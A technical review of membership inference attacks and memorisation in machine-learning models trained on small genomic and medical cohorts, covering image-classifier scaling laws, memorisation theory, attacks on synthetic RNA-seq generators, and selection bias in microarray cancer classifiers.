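Tobaben and colleagues then attacked real classifiers. They took two networks trained on a large collection of general photographs and trained a new final layer on each of six image datasets, with 2 to 100 classes each. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images. They ran LiRA with 256 reference models and took the median over six repetitions.

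Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue labelled by whether they contain tumour, gave the longest series:

| Images per class (S) | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.266 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 1,024 | 0.191 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| 16,384 | 0.118 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 32,768 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 65,536 | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

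At a false-positive rate of 1%, random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.010. The attack's true-positive rate exceeded that by 0.076 with 256 images per class and by 0.004 with 32,768.

Classes the size of a rare subtype were much more exposed. With 32 images per class, the TPR at an FPR of 1% ranged from 19% for Patch Camelyon to 45% for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. With eight images per class, it was 66% for CIFAR-10, even though that classifier was 92.7% accurate on new images. High accuracy on new cases therefore does not show that a model trained on small classes is safe. The TPR generally fell as classes grew, but for photographs of pets sorted by breed, it rose from 34% with eight images per class to 44% with 16, before falling to 31% with 32.

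To summarise the results, Tobaben and colleagues fitted the equation

log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S log₁₀ S + β_C log₁₀ C + β₀,

where C is now the number of classes. The theory predicts that β_S is −0.5 and β_C is 0.

| FPR | β_S | β_C | β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.314 |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | −0.173 |

The equation explained at least 93% of the variation in the results it was fitted to, and 79–91% of the variation for a different pre-trained network. The steeper decline at low false positive rates is consistent with the centroid model, in which the square-root approximation holds only for larger classes when the false positive rate is low.

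### More classes

The centroid model does not explain why the number of classes made a difference. When Tobaben and colleagues kept S at 32 and used random subsets of the CIFAR-100 classes, the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 9% with two classes to 35% with 64. Each image became easier to detect even though the training set was 32 times larger. The trend was less regular than the trend for S. For a set of aerial photographs, the TPR was 25% with eight classes, 20% with 16 and 33% with 32.

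A research team usually has a fixed number of patients and can choose how finely to classify them. Using more classes increases C and reduces S. According to the fitted equation, dividing the same records into ten equal classes instead of two would make TPR − FPR about 3.3 times as large at an FPR of 1%.

### The most exposed records

The average TPR is a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed images. Tobaben and colleagues used 257 models to measure the TPR for each Patch Camelyon image at an FPR of 10%. For images at the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of exposure, the excess over guessing fell as a power of the number of images per class, with exponents between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. For the single most exposed image, the exponent was only −0.27. Halving that image's excess would take about 13 times as many images per class, compared with four times under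 the square-root law. With 65,536 images per class, LiRA still detected the most exposed image at least 49% of the time, while the average TPR was 10.5%.

The decline may be slow partly because a larger dataset is more likely to include an extreme image. This doesn't make memorisation less of a concern for the person whose record is extreme.

Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how large each of two classes would have to be for an attack to do no better than differential privacy would allow. With ε = 1, for example, differential privacy caps the TPR at about 2.7% when the FPR is 1%. They used δ = 0.00001 throughout:

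| ε | Average record, 1% FPR | Average record, 0.1% FPR | Most exposed record, 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2,700 per class | 19,000 per class | 7 million per class |
| 0.50 | 16,000 per class | 88,000 per class | 260 million per class |
| 0.25 | 69,000 per class | 320,000 per class | 5.5 billion per class |

The largest figures are extrapolations far beyond the data. Even a dataset of the required size would match the cap only for one attack at one false positive rate, whereas differential privacy limits every attack. Still, the figures show that no rare disease cohort could protect its most exposed patients by recruiting more people.

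### Why the law may not carry over to genes

The networks in these experiments had already learned general visual features from other data, and only the final layer was trained on the sensitive images. Developers often train genomic classifiers from scratch on the patients' data alone. The fitted equation underestimates exposure in image models trained from scratch. For a CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 images per class, it predicts a TPR of 3.4% at an FPR of 1%, but Carlini and colleagues' attack reached about 11%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 images per class, it predicts 14%, but the attack reached about 40%. Carlini and colleagues' use of altered copies of each image may explain part of the difference.

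The law also fails completely when the shift caused by a record does not become small compared with the spread of the outputs as S grows. This is the case in a minimum-norm fit with more genes than patients, because members' outputs always equal their labels. With 20,000 genes, increasing the patients per class from 20 to 200 leaves those outputs unchanged, so an attacker who knows the labels and sees precise outputs can detect members equally well in both cases.

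Even if the exponent holds for genes, the level of exposure at a given S may be quite different. In the centroid model, that level depends on the effective number of features, so a value fitted to an image network's outputs is not evidence about expression profiles. The proof also assumes normally distributed records, whereas expression data are skewed, and Tobaben and colleagues leave heavy-tailed data to future work.

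Finally, the experiments compared different models, each with classes of equal size, so they did not test a class of 40 against a class of 562 inside the same model. With such unequal classes, a training algorithm that minimises total error may largely ignore the small class, which would probably reduce that class's exposure. A developer may give the small class's patients extra weight to prevent this, which would probably increase their exposure.

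### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that preventing memorisation often reduces accuracy. Many populations are long-tailed, meaning that a large share of their members belong to subgroups that are individually rare. A training set of n records then includes many subgroups that appear only once. Such a subgroup may be so rare that it will never appear again, or it may account for around one in n future cases, and the training data cannot show which.

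The cost of misclassifying these subgroups depends on how common they are likely to be. If α is the frequency of a subgroup, its expected frequency after appearing once among n records is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where E is the average over the frequencies that subgroups in this kind of population tend to have. A model that gets every such subgroup wrong loses about τ times the number of these subgroups in accuracy.

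*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, by Brown, Bun and colleagues, gives an example of how this can force a model to memorise records of no value. In a version scaled to a training set of 200 patients, half the population belongs to 200 moderately rare subgroups, each with a frequency of about 0.25%. The other half is spread over an astronomical number of extremely rare subgroups. A typical training set contains exactly one patient from each of about 61 moderately rare subgroups and about 100 extremely rare ones. Classifying the 61 subgroups correctly adds about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while classifying the 100 correctly adds almost nothing. Because the training algorithm cannot tell the two kinds apart, it has to memorise all 161 patients to gain the 15 points.

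Feldman's argument concerns labels, so it does not by itself explain why a model would retain a patient's gene readings.

### When a model must store whole profiles

Brown and colleagues showed that accuracy can require this too. In one of their tasks, every feature is either on or off, and the model has to assign a new record to its subgroup. Each subgroup has a small set of features that are the same in all its members, and the remaining features are random. When the training set contains only one member of a subgroup, the algorithm cannot determine which of that record's features define the subgroup, so it has to keep nearly all of them.

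Suppose there are 200 subgroups with one training patient each, and 20,000 on/off genes, 600 of which are set the same way in every patient of a given subgroup. Two unrelated patients match on about 10,000 genes, with a standard deviation of 71, while two patients from the same subgroup match on about 10,300. If the model compares a new patient with all 200 stored profiles, the closest match is from the right subgroup about nine times in ten. If the model has kept only a random quarter of the genes, the gap between same-subgroup and unrelated patients shrinks to about 75 matches, with a standard deviation of 35, and the closest match is right fewer than three times in ten.

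For tasks like this one, any nearly optimal model must therefore store on the order of n × p bits about its training records, whatever its type or training algorithm. This excludes information about the subgroups themselves. For some of these tasks, someone who already knew the subgroups could write an equally accurate model whose size grows only with the logarithm of p.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could extract the stored information from logistic regression models and neural networks trained on synthetic data from the subgroup task. The attacker could only query a model, and searched for inputs that the model assigned to a given subgroup with high probability. For subgroups with a single training record, the attacker recovered over 97% of that record's bits on average. This shows that extraction is possible for data built to match the theory, but it doesn't estimate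 how much an attacker could recover from a classifier trained on gene expression.

The proof relies on a large share of the training records each being the only one from its subgroup. With 200 equally common subgroups, a training set of 200 patients has about 74 such records. A set of 400 has about 54, and a set of about 1,060 has only five. The proof therefore gives little information about larger cohorts, even if every subgroup is still small.

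### How the requirement eases with more patients

Feldman and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025 to subgroups with several training records. They reason that an accurate model must contain some information about patients it has never seen, and that it can only get this from the training patients. Because the profiles of training patients are weakly correlated with those of new patients, only a small fraction of what the model stores about a training patient is useful for a new one. The model therefore has to store a great deal to classify the new patient correctly. Averaging over more patients removes some individual variation, so a larger fraction of the stored information is useful.

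How quickly the requirement falls depends on how the subgroup differs from everyone else:

- **Small shifts in many features.** The necessary amount is roughly proportional to 1/S. A simple algorithm comes close to this limit by averaging the S profiles and keeping only about p/S of the features. For on/off features, almost no memorisation is necessary once S is well above √p, which is 141 for 20,000 genes.
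- **A few features that are identical in all members.** The requirement falls by a factor of about four with each additional patient, so five patients reduce it to about 1/256 of the original amount. Most random features soon differ between at least two patients, and the algorithm can then discard them.

Subtypes defined by expression are probably closer to the first pattern, because a disease process usually changes many genes to some degree. A subtype in which every patient has the same few mutations is closer to the second. These results are all for subgroups distinct enough for an algorithm to recognise from a single training record.

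Feldman and colleagues also showed that memorisation requirements add up when a population has many subgroups. With k equally common subgroups and about k log k records, almost no subgroup appears only once, but an accurate model must still store on the order of n × p bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Memorisation can therefore still be necessary when every subgroup includes a few patients.

### Do rare disease subtypes fit the assumptions?

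The smallest of the five subtypes in the TCGA breast cancer cohort, normal-like, has 40 patients. If each subtype were one uniform group, the model would need to store only about 1/40 as much for the normal-like subtype as it would if that subtype had a single patient. In that case, the theorems don't imply that an accurate five-subtype classifier must memorise much about its patients. If such a classifier does expose them, the training method is a more likely cause than any requirement of the task.

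A cohort is a much better fit if many different genetic faults cause similar symptoms and each fault has only one or two patients. A common subtype is also a much better fit if it contains many small, unrecognised subgroups and these affect the label. If the model only has to separate tumours from healthy tissue, and a rare subgroup of tumours looks much like the common ones, it can classify the rare subgroup correctly without memorising any patient's record.

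The proofs also assume that subgroups are unrelated. Real subtypes share biological processes, so patients with one subtype can help a model learn which genes matter for another. Brown and colleagues call this independence assumption a significant simplification for language and images, and expect that weaker versions of their results would hold without it. They consider it essential that the records mix useful and irrelevant information and that the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

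Outside knowledge weakens the second condition. If earlier studies have established that 50 genes distinguish the subtypes, a model restricted to those genes can store at most 50 readings per patient instead of 20,000. Choosing the 50 genes from the same patients' data lacks this benefit, because the choice can reveal information about those patients. Pre-training the model on other people's tissue samples could also help. Feldman and Zhang found far less memorisation in fine-tuned image networks than in those trained from scratch.

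Correlation between genes also reduces the requirement, because a profile whose genes move together contains less independent information than p separate readings.

The theorems apply only to models whose accuracy is close to the best possible. A developer can memorise less by accepting more errors, but in a long-tailed population those errors fall mainly on patients from rare subgroups. In the example with 200 patients, a model that memorised none of the 161 would lose 15 percentage points of accuracy overall, and nearly all the additional errors would affect patients in the 61 moderately rare subgroups.

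## Attacks on models trained on genomic data

The proofs suggest that training records should be easy to detect when a classifier is trained on many more genes than patients. Few researchers have tested this on genomic data, and their results range from slightly better than guessing to detecting most of the training patients. The strongest results come from attacks on models that generate artificial patient records rather than on classifiers.

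### An early attack on genotype classifiers

In 2021 Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict yeast growth from 28,820 genetic variants. They randomly split 4,390 yeasts into a private set for the target model and a public set for the attacker. Their privacy settings imply that the target trained on about 1,504 records, so it had about 19 times as many variants as training records.

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of target model, a Lasso and a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring variants. They trained each with and without the Lasso's penalty, which makes a model sparse by setting most of its weights to zero. The attacker used Shokri and colleagues' method, with one reference model of the same design and settings as the target. A classifier made of ten shallow decision trees told members from non-members.

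| Target model | Accuracy on new yeasts | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, no penalty | 79.1% | 57.3% |
| Lasso, sparse | 79.6% | 56.3% |
| Neural network, no penalty | 78.9% | 57.3% |
| Neural network, sparse | 79.4% | 56.3% |

Chen and colleagues compare these attack accuracies with the 50% expected from guessing. That baseline is right only if half of the tested records were members, and they do not state what share were. If half were members, the membership advantage was 0.15 without the penalty and 0.13 with it.

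In Chen and colleagues' experiment, sparsity lowered the attack's accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy varied between repeated attacks on the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the effect is small but probably real. It agrees with Tan and colleagues' theory, in which a penalty makes detection harder for an attacker who knows the label. Chen and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, and a stronger one might have had a larger effect.

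Chen and colleagues also trained the models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. As ε fell, the target models became less accurate, slowly at first and then rapidly. The attack on the Lasso weakened along a similar curve, while the attack on the neural network gave unstable results below ε = 10. They chose ε = 10 as the best compromise. At that setting the formal guarantee is very weak, because it allows an attack to detect more than 99.99% of members at an FPR of 1%. The protection they observed against their own attack is therefore little evidence of protection against stronger ones.

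Sparse models leaked less than the others at the same ε but lost more accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the noise, which harms a model more when it relies on a few large weights.

### Why the attack fell so far short of the theory

With about 19 independent features per record, Tan and colleagues' 2022 formulas give an advantage of roughly 0.6, or 80% attack accuracy, even if the attacker does not know the label. Chen and colleagues' attacker knew the label but reached only 57%.

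The attack on the yeast classifiers was weak because it used a single reference model and applied the same rule to every record with a given label. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, LiRA was only about four percentage points more accurate than an attack of this type, but it detected 28 times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A better attack on the yeast classifiers might therefore add little average accuracy but still identify many more training records with confidence.

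Average accuracy also does not show how exposure varies between records. An attack could reach 57% accuracy by identifying 15% of members without error or by doing slightly better than guessing on every record.

The classes were also large, with about 750 training records each if the two growth categories were equal in size. For two classes of this size, the equation that Tobaben and colleagues fitted to image classifiers predicts a TPR of about 18% at an FPR of 10%. In their centroid model, that corresponds to an attack accuracy of 57%. The close match is partly luck, because the equation describes a stronger attack on a different kind of data.

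Linked variants are another plausible cause. Every yeast inherited its DNA from the same two parental strains in long stretches, so neighbouring variants usually have the same origin. If the 28,820 variants behaved like 400 independent features, a least-squares fit to 1,504 records would no longer reproduce the outcomes exactly, and its typical error would be only about a quarter smaller on training records than on new ones. An attacker who used the best threshold on that error would be right about 57% of the time, but I chose 400 to match the result.

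The true number could be higher or lower, and Chen and colleagues did not estimate it. Class size and linkage could each account for the whole shortfall, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

It is also unclear whether the models fitted their training labels exactly, as the theory assumes. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on new yeasts but not on the training records.

Their own explanation is that a reference model can hardly imitate the target when the data have so many dimensions. However, the attack needs only the outputs for members and non-members to differ in the same way in both models, even though models trained on different yeasts may have very different weights. In Tan and colleagues' theory, training on a large dataset pulls every record's output towards its label with the same strength. Two models trained on equally large samples should therefore have similar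 output patterns even if their weights have little in common. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked equally well when the reference models' data did not overlap with the target's.

Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of variants, so their results do not test the explanation. Repeating the attack with random sets of 300 and 3,000 variants, and with all 28,820, would test it.

### Averages of small disease groups

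Backes, Berrang and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Privacy in MicroRNA-based Studies*, attacked published averages instead of a trained model. Their results are relevant to classifiers that store class centroids, because a centroid is also an average. MicroRNAs are small RNA molecules that regulate genes, and many diseases change their levels in the blood. The dataset had 466 usable microRNA measurements for each of 1,049 people, of whom 94 were healthy and the rest had one of 19 diseases.

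The attacker has a person's microRNA profile, the averages for a study group and the averages for the wider population. The attacker uses a likelihood-ratio test to estimate whether the profile fits the group better than the population. In the smallest group, 13 people with stomach tumours, the test correctly flagged ten members (77%). It wrongly flagged about nine of the other 1,036 people, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.9%.

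The test succeeded partly by recognising the disease. The non-members were healthy or had other diseases, so a stomach tumour patient would tend to resemble the group's average even if they had not taken part. Backes and colleagues found that, at an FPR of 10%, the test detected about 60% of a group of 124 people with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, but only about 25% of 124 people chosen at random from the whole dataset. A fairer evaluation for the disease groups would use non-members with the same disease.

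The random groups can be used to test the square-root rule for centroids. If the 466 microRNAs are assumed to carry as much individual variation as 40 independent features, the rule predicts a TPR of 42% for groups of 35 and 24% for groups of 124, at an FPR of 10%. Backes and colleagues measured just over 40% and about 25%, so the same assumed value fits both results.

The formula derived by Backes and colleagues predicts 34% and 15%. Under this formula, the number of microRNAs an attacker needs grows with the square of the group size, whereas under the square-root rule it grows in direct proportion. The derivation treats the average of the other participants as exactly equal to the population average, which is a poor approximation for small groups. Backes and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their limited reference population, which may also contribute.

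They advise researchers to publish averages only for groups of at least a couple of hundred people. That minimum depends on the number of microRNAs known at the time, so a study that publishes averages for 20,000 genes might need larger groups. Withholding some averages did little to stop the attack. Adding enough noise made the attack little better than guessing, but for small groups the noise was larger than most of the averages.

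### Few tests of expression classifiers

Very few studies have tested membership attacks on classifiers trained on gene expression. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, name Chen and colleagues' study as the only one of membership attacks on genomic machine learning outside language models. Two other experiments are closely related, but neither settles whether these classifiers memorise their training records.

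Hüseyinoglu, Martin and Uysal tried to recover whole training records from a network that separated breast tumours from healthy tissue. Their paper, *Reconstructability of Training Data Enhances with Increasing Spatial Correlation*, came from a student project at the Technical University of Munich. They reduced 60,660 genes to 784 features. The attacker had the network's weights and used a method that had previously recovered training images.

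The method failed. The best reconstructions differed from the nearest training record by an average of 0.85 per feature, where each feature ranged from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every feature would have given an error of at most 0.5.

The failed reconstruction is weak evidence that expression classifiers are safe. The method works only on networks of a restricted type, and the attacked network misclassified 41% of new samples but only 2% of its training samples. Because it had overfitted so badly, a membership attack might well have succeeded. A standard network reached up to 97% accuracy on new samples, but the method's mathematical assumptions do not hold for it. Hüseyinoglu and colleagues suggest that images are easier to reconstruct because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and their tests on artificial images support this.

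Pathade and Patil (2025), in *Securing Genomic Data Against Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Environments*, report much more successful attacks. They simulated five hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging records. Of the records their attacks labelled as members, 79% had been used for training. But each hospital trained on 80% of its records, so if the attacks were tested on all the records, labelling every record a member would have been right 80% of the time. The data were also simulated, with 20,000 people and only 100 variants, so they do not represent a small cohort with many genes.

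### Generators of synthetic patients

Researchers have done more work on generators, models that produce artificial expression profiles resembling those of real patients. A hospital might release these synthetic profiles when it cannot share the originals. The attacker sees only the synthetic profiles and checks whether a real person's profile is unusually close to one of them. A more refined attack also measures how close that person's profile is to those of a reference set of real people who were not in the training data, because a typical profile will be close to many others.

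*Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generators that came out of a public contest, the CAMDA 2025 Health Privacy Challenge. The data covered 978 genes in two TCGA cohorts, one of 1,094 breast cancer patients and one that pooled 4,398 patients with 12 types of cancer. Each generator trained on four-fifths of a cohort, and the remaining fifth served as non-members. The researchers ran seven kinds of attack and reported the most successful one for each generator.

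They also trained classifiers on the synthetic profiles and tested them on real patients. The last two columns below give the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false identifications, as a share of the score for a classifier trained on real data.

| Generator | Attack AUC | F1, breast cohort | F1, pooled cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional variational autoencoder | Up to 0.91 | 98% | 99% |
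| Diffusion model | Up to 0.57 | 95% | 99% |
| Multivariate normal | Up to 0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| Autoencoder with differential privacy, ε = 4 | About 0.5 | 47% | 78% |
| Graphical model with differential privacy, ε = 4 | About 0.5 | 85% | 91% |
| CTGAN | About 0.5 | 33% | 9% |

The conditional variational autoencoder leaked the most, with a TPR of up to 92% at an FPR of 10%. This neural network compresses each profile into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it, given the patient's cancer type or subtype. The same design with differential privacy had almost no measurable leakage but produced much less useful data, especially from the smaller cohort. The graphical model, which builds profiles from noisy statistics on single genes and pairs of genes, preserved more useful information, but one attack still detected members of its training set more often than chance in the pooled cohort.

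Low leakage can also mean that a generator has learned very little. CTGAN, a network designed for tables of mixed data types, leaked little, as measured by the attacks' AUC, but the profiles it generated were nearly useless for training a classifier.

Some of the reported detection rates are hard to reconcile with the AUCs. For the diffusion model and another network, Öztürk and colleagues give AUCs of no more than 0.57 but TPRs of up to 72% at an FPR of 10%. A TPR that high implies an AUC of at least about 0.65, because the TPR cannot fall as the threshold loosens. One attack reached a TPR of nearly 100% against CTGAN, which Öztürk and colleagues interpret as a sign that the generator had collapsed, meaning its output had little variety. Tied scores may explain these rates. If every candidate receives the same score, no threshold gives an FPR of exactly 10%, and a program may report the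 next available point, where the attack flags everyone. The figures for the autoencoder do not have this problem.

The multivariate normal generator may be less private than its AUC suggests. It calculates the average profile and covariance matrix of each subtype, then draws new profiles from the matching normal distribution. The training set has only about 32 normal-like patients, so the covariance matrix for that subtype describes variation in only about 31 directions. Every synthetic normal-like profile is therefore a weighted sum of those patients' profiles, apart from the effect of a small constant added for numerical stability.

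An attacker could exploit this by checking whether a person's profile is almost exactly a weighted sum of the synthetic ones. Only members should pass this check, unless the constant is large enough to make members and non-members hard to distinguish. All five breast cancer subtypes have fewer training patients than genes, so the check should work for each. None of the seven attacks in the benchmark used it.

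Öztürk and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the attacks they ran. They did not try LiRA or measure each patient's exposure separately. However, they gave the attacker profiles processed exactly like the training data, which an outsider with measurements from another laboratory would not have.

### Where the individual signal lies

Tucker and colleagues looked for the parts of a profile that best reveal membership. They attacked the same kind of autoencoder in the 2026 edition of the contest, again with 978 genes. They started with an attack that compares a person's distance to the nearest synthetic profile with that to the nearest reference profile. At a false positive rate of 1%, this attack detected 20% of members in the breast cohort and 38% in the pooled cohort.

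They then removed the 100 main axes of variation from every profile before measuring the distances. In the pooled cohort, these axes account for 91% of the variance and mostly reflect cancer type and other broad patterns, which a good generator reproduces whether or not a given patient was in the training set. The remaining variation is closer to individual differences, and using it alone raised the TPR from 38% to 60%. This is consistent with the theory of benign overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of individual records along the many directions with little variance.

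The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 38% is an average over three target models in a more thorough test. The 60% comes from a single random split, and Tucker and colleagues call it indicative. In the breast cohort, the same step lowered the TPR from 20% to 15%. That cohort had no separate reference set, so Tucker and colleagues calculated the main axes partly from the people they were testing.

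In the breast cohort, comparing each patient only with synthetic profiles of the same subtype raised the TPR from 20% to about 34%, again in a single split. Without this restriction, a patient's nearest synthetic neighbour often belongs to another subtype, because the five subtypes overlap, and so reveals little about membership. In the pooled cohort, where the cancer types are well separated, the restriction made almost no difference.

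Choosing genes for their biological role did not improve the attack. Tucker and colleagues searched 86,098 configurations of known biological pathways, and the best set of 63 genes performed worse than all 978 in both cohorts. They reason that pathways capture what patients have in common, while an attacker needs the differences between them. The smaller number of genes could also explain the result, and a comparison with 63 randomly chosen genes would help show which matters more.

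### Leakage without an extreme shortage of patients

These generators were all trained on data with far fewer than 500 genes per patient. In the benchmark, the autoencoder leaked heavily in both cohorts, even though the breast cohort had only about 1.1 genes per training patient and the pooled cohort about 0.3.

Tucker and colleagues' basic attack detected nearly twice as many members in the pooled cohort as in the breast cohort, even though the pooled cohort had four times as many patients for the same number of genes. They attribute most of the difference between the cohorts to the missing reference set. This is a good explanation for why removing the main axes helped in only one cohort, but it does not explain the difference that existed before the axes were removed, because a simpler attack that uses no reference set also detected more members in the pooled cohort (35%) than in the breast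 cohort (20%).

A shortage of patients relative to genes is therefore not the only cause of leakage. The pooled cohort has more classes, and Tobaben and colleagues found that image classifiers with more classes tended to leak more. Its patients also differ more from one another, which may make a near match to a synthetic profile stronger evidence that a patient was in the training data. The length of training may matter too. To test these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of patients within one cohort while keeping everything else the same.

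The results for generators cannot be assumed to hold for classifiers. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce all 978 readings of every patient, while a classifier is trained only to get the label right, so training pushes a generator much harder to store individual profiles. The generator's number of parameters may also matter more than the number of genes, since a neural network can be heavily overparameterised even when patients outnumber genes.

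Genomic language models, which learn to predict DNA sequences letter by letter or from surrounding letters, can reproduce longer pieces of their training data. Nemecek and colleagues planted artificial sequences in the training data of four such models and found measurable memorisation in all of them. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), Mao, Wang and colleagues recovered 22 uniquely matching segments of at least 500 letters from the model Evo 2. Only four remained after the strictest check for similar sequences that could explain the match. The segments came from public DNA of bacterial viruses and plasmids (small DNA molecules found mainly in bacteria), so no patient's data were involved.

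### What an attacker would learn

A successful attack proves that a model leaks information about its training data, but the harm depends on what the attacker already knew. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that these attacks threaten privacy only if they are almost always right when they identify a record as part of the training data and also reveal something new to the attacker.

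Tucker and colleagues' best result, a true positive rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 1%, does not give near certainty in a broad search. If one candidate in 100 is a member, only 38% of the people the attack flags will be members. If the attacker already has reason to think the chance is one in two, the figure rises to 98%. Requiring near certainty seems too strict for medical data, however, because an employer or insurer might act on a 38% chance that someone has a serious illness.

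The second condition matters more for these cohorts. The profiles come from tumour samples, so anyone who holds one probably already knows that the person had cancer, and learning that the person was also in TCGA adds little. An attacker could, however, have someone's blood microRNA data or genotype without knowing the diagnosis. The attacks on tumour profiles are therefore better evidence of how much the models memorise than of how much harm an attacker could do.

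The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a per-patient audit of an expression classifier trained on a small cohort with thousands of genes. Researchers could run one on public data by repeatedly training classifiers on 200 of the roughly 1,090 TCGA breast cancer patients. This would leave almost 900 non-members with the same disease, more than twice the 368 needed to show that a false positive rate is below 1%. Researchers could vary the number of patients, the number of genes and the size of the smallest subtype one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the leakage.

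## How classifiers built on small cohorts perform on other patients

In the early 2000s, researchers began to publish cancer classifiers based on microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The studies typically had 10 to 100 tissue samples, and some reported almost no errors. Reanalyses found much higher error rates, partly because the original researchers had unintentionally used the test patients to build the classifiers.

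### How a useless classifier can look excellent

Small studies rarely have enough patients for a separate test set, so researchers usually use cross-validation. They divide the patients into groups, often ten, train a classifier on all but one group and test it on the group left out. They repeat this until each group has been tested once. The share of all patients misclassified is the estimate of the error rate on new patients.

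A cross-validated error estimate can be far too low if the researchers first choose the genes using every patient's label. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They take 50 samples and 5,000 features unrelated to the labels, keep the 100 features that best match the labels, and only then cross-validate. The estimated error is about 3%, but the true error is 50%. The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* give a similar example with an estimated error of zero, and the lecturers write that they have seen this mistake in many high-profile genomics papers.

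With 50 samples, an irrelevant feature typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the labels, positive or negative. The 100 most correlated of 5,000 such features average about 0.38, so each differs between the two classes by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Together, these 100 features separate the classes by about 8 standard deviations. The test patients follow this chance pattern because their labels helped to select the features, but new patients do not follow it.

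The correct procedure treats gene selection as part of training:

1. Divide the patients into ten groups at random, keeping all samples from one patient together.
2. Set one group aside, including its labels.
3. Choose the genes and all other settings using only the other nine groups, then train the classifier.
4. Count its errors on the group set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 for each of the other groups and add up the errors.
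6. Build the final classifier from all the patients, using the same procedure.

Each round usually selects different genes, so the result estimates how well the whole procedure works, not how well one particular list of genes does. Simon (2006) warned that biomedical scientists, statisticians and computer scientists often overlook the need to start from scratch in every round.

A milder form of the bias arises when researchers choose candidate gene sets correctly but use the same test patients both to pick the best set and to report its error. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes the two forms and lists nine publications with the severe one. Researchers can avoid the milder form by using a second cross-validation inside step 3 to choose between the candidates.

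### Selection bias in published cancer data

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the bias in two well-known datasets. They used a simple linear classifier and added genes one at a time, keeping those that most reduced the error:

| | Colon tissue | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 40 tumours, 22 normal | 47 of one type, 25 of another |
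| Genes measured | 2,000 | 7,129 |
| Error when all samples helped to choose the genes | 6.5% | 0% |
| Error when each round chose its own genes | About 15% | About 5% |

The low error rates came from classifiers with only three genes, chosen from thousands.

Ambroise and McLachlan then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene was truly related to the labels, and trained support vector machines on the shuffled data. With 128 selected genes, these classifiers made no errors on their training samples and almost none in the flawed cross-validation. Even with eight genes, the flawed estimate of the error rate was only about 10%. The corrected estimates were 40–45%, about the same as guessing. Someone who guessed "tumour" at random 65% of the time, matching the share of tumours, would be wrong in 46% of cases.

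Samples with doubtful labels can have a similar effect. Other researchers had questioned the labels of six of the colon samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted these six, the selection bias almost disappeared. They point out that any classifier will have a low error rate if researchers remove every sample that is hard to classify.

### How little a small test set can show

Even a properly conducted test is imprecise when it includes few patients. If a classifier correctly classifies 32 of 40 new patients, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 6.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 12 points either way. The exact 95% interval runs from 64% to 91%, so the same result could come from a barely useful classifier or a very good one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 patients.

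Cross-validation uses every patient for testing, but its usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Each patient also helps to train the models tested on the others, so the errors are not independent. In a simulation in *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021), intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

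Repeating the random split hundreds of times does not solve the problem either, because it adds no patients. *Analysis of Gene Expression Using Gene Sets Discriminates Cancer Patients*, a study of side effects from radiotherapy, obtained a narrow interval from 500 repeats. The paper notes that an error rate of 14% in an independent test of 12 samples would have an interval from 0% to 35%. The error in its validation set was 33%.

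### Different patients, different genes

Repeatedly splitting patients into training and test sets is a good way to find out how much a result depends on which patients were used for training. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, used this method on the seven largest published studies that had tried to predict cancer outcome from gene expression. For each study, they drew many random training sets, selected the 50 genes most closely related to outcome in each training set, and tested the resulting classifier on the remaining patients.

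In five of the seven studies, the classifiers did no better than chance. The published results were generally more optimistic than the reanalysis, which Michiels and colleagues attribute to inadequate validation. But failing to beat chance in a small study does not prove that gene expression contains no information about the outcome. In all but one of the studies, the error fell as the training sets grew, which suggests that some of the classifiers were trained on too few patients.

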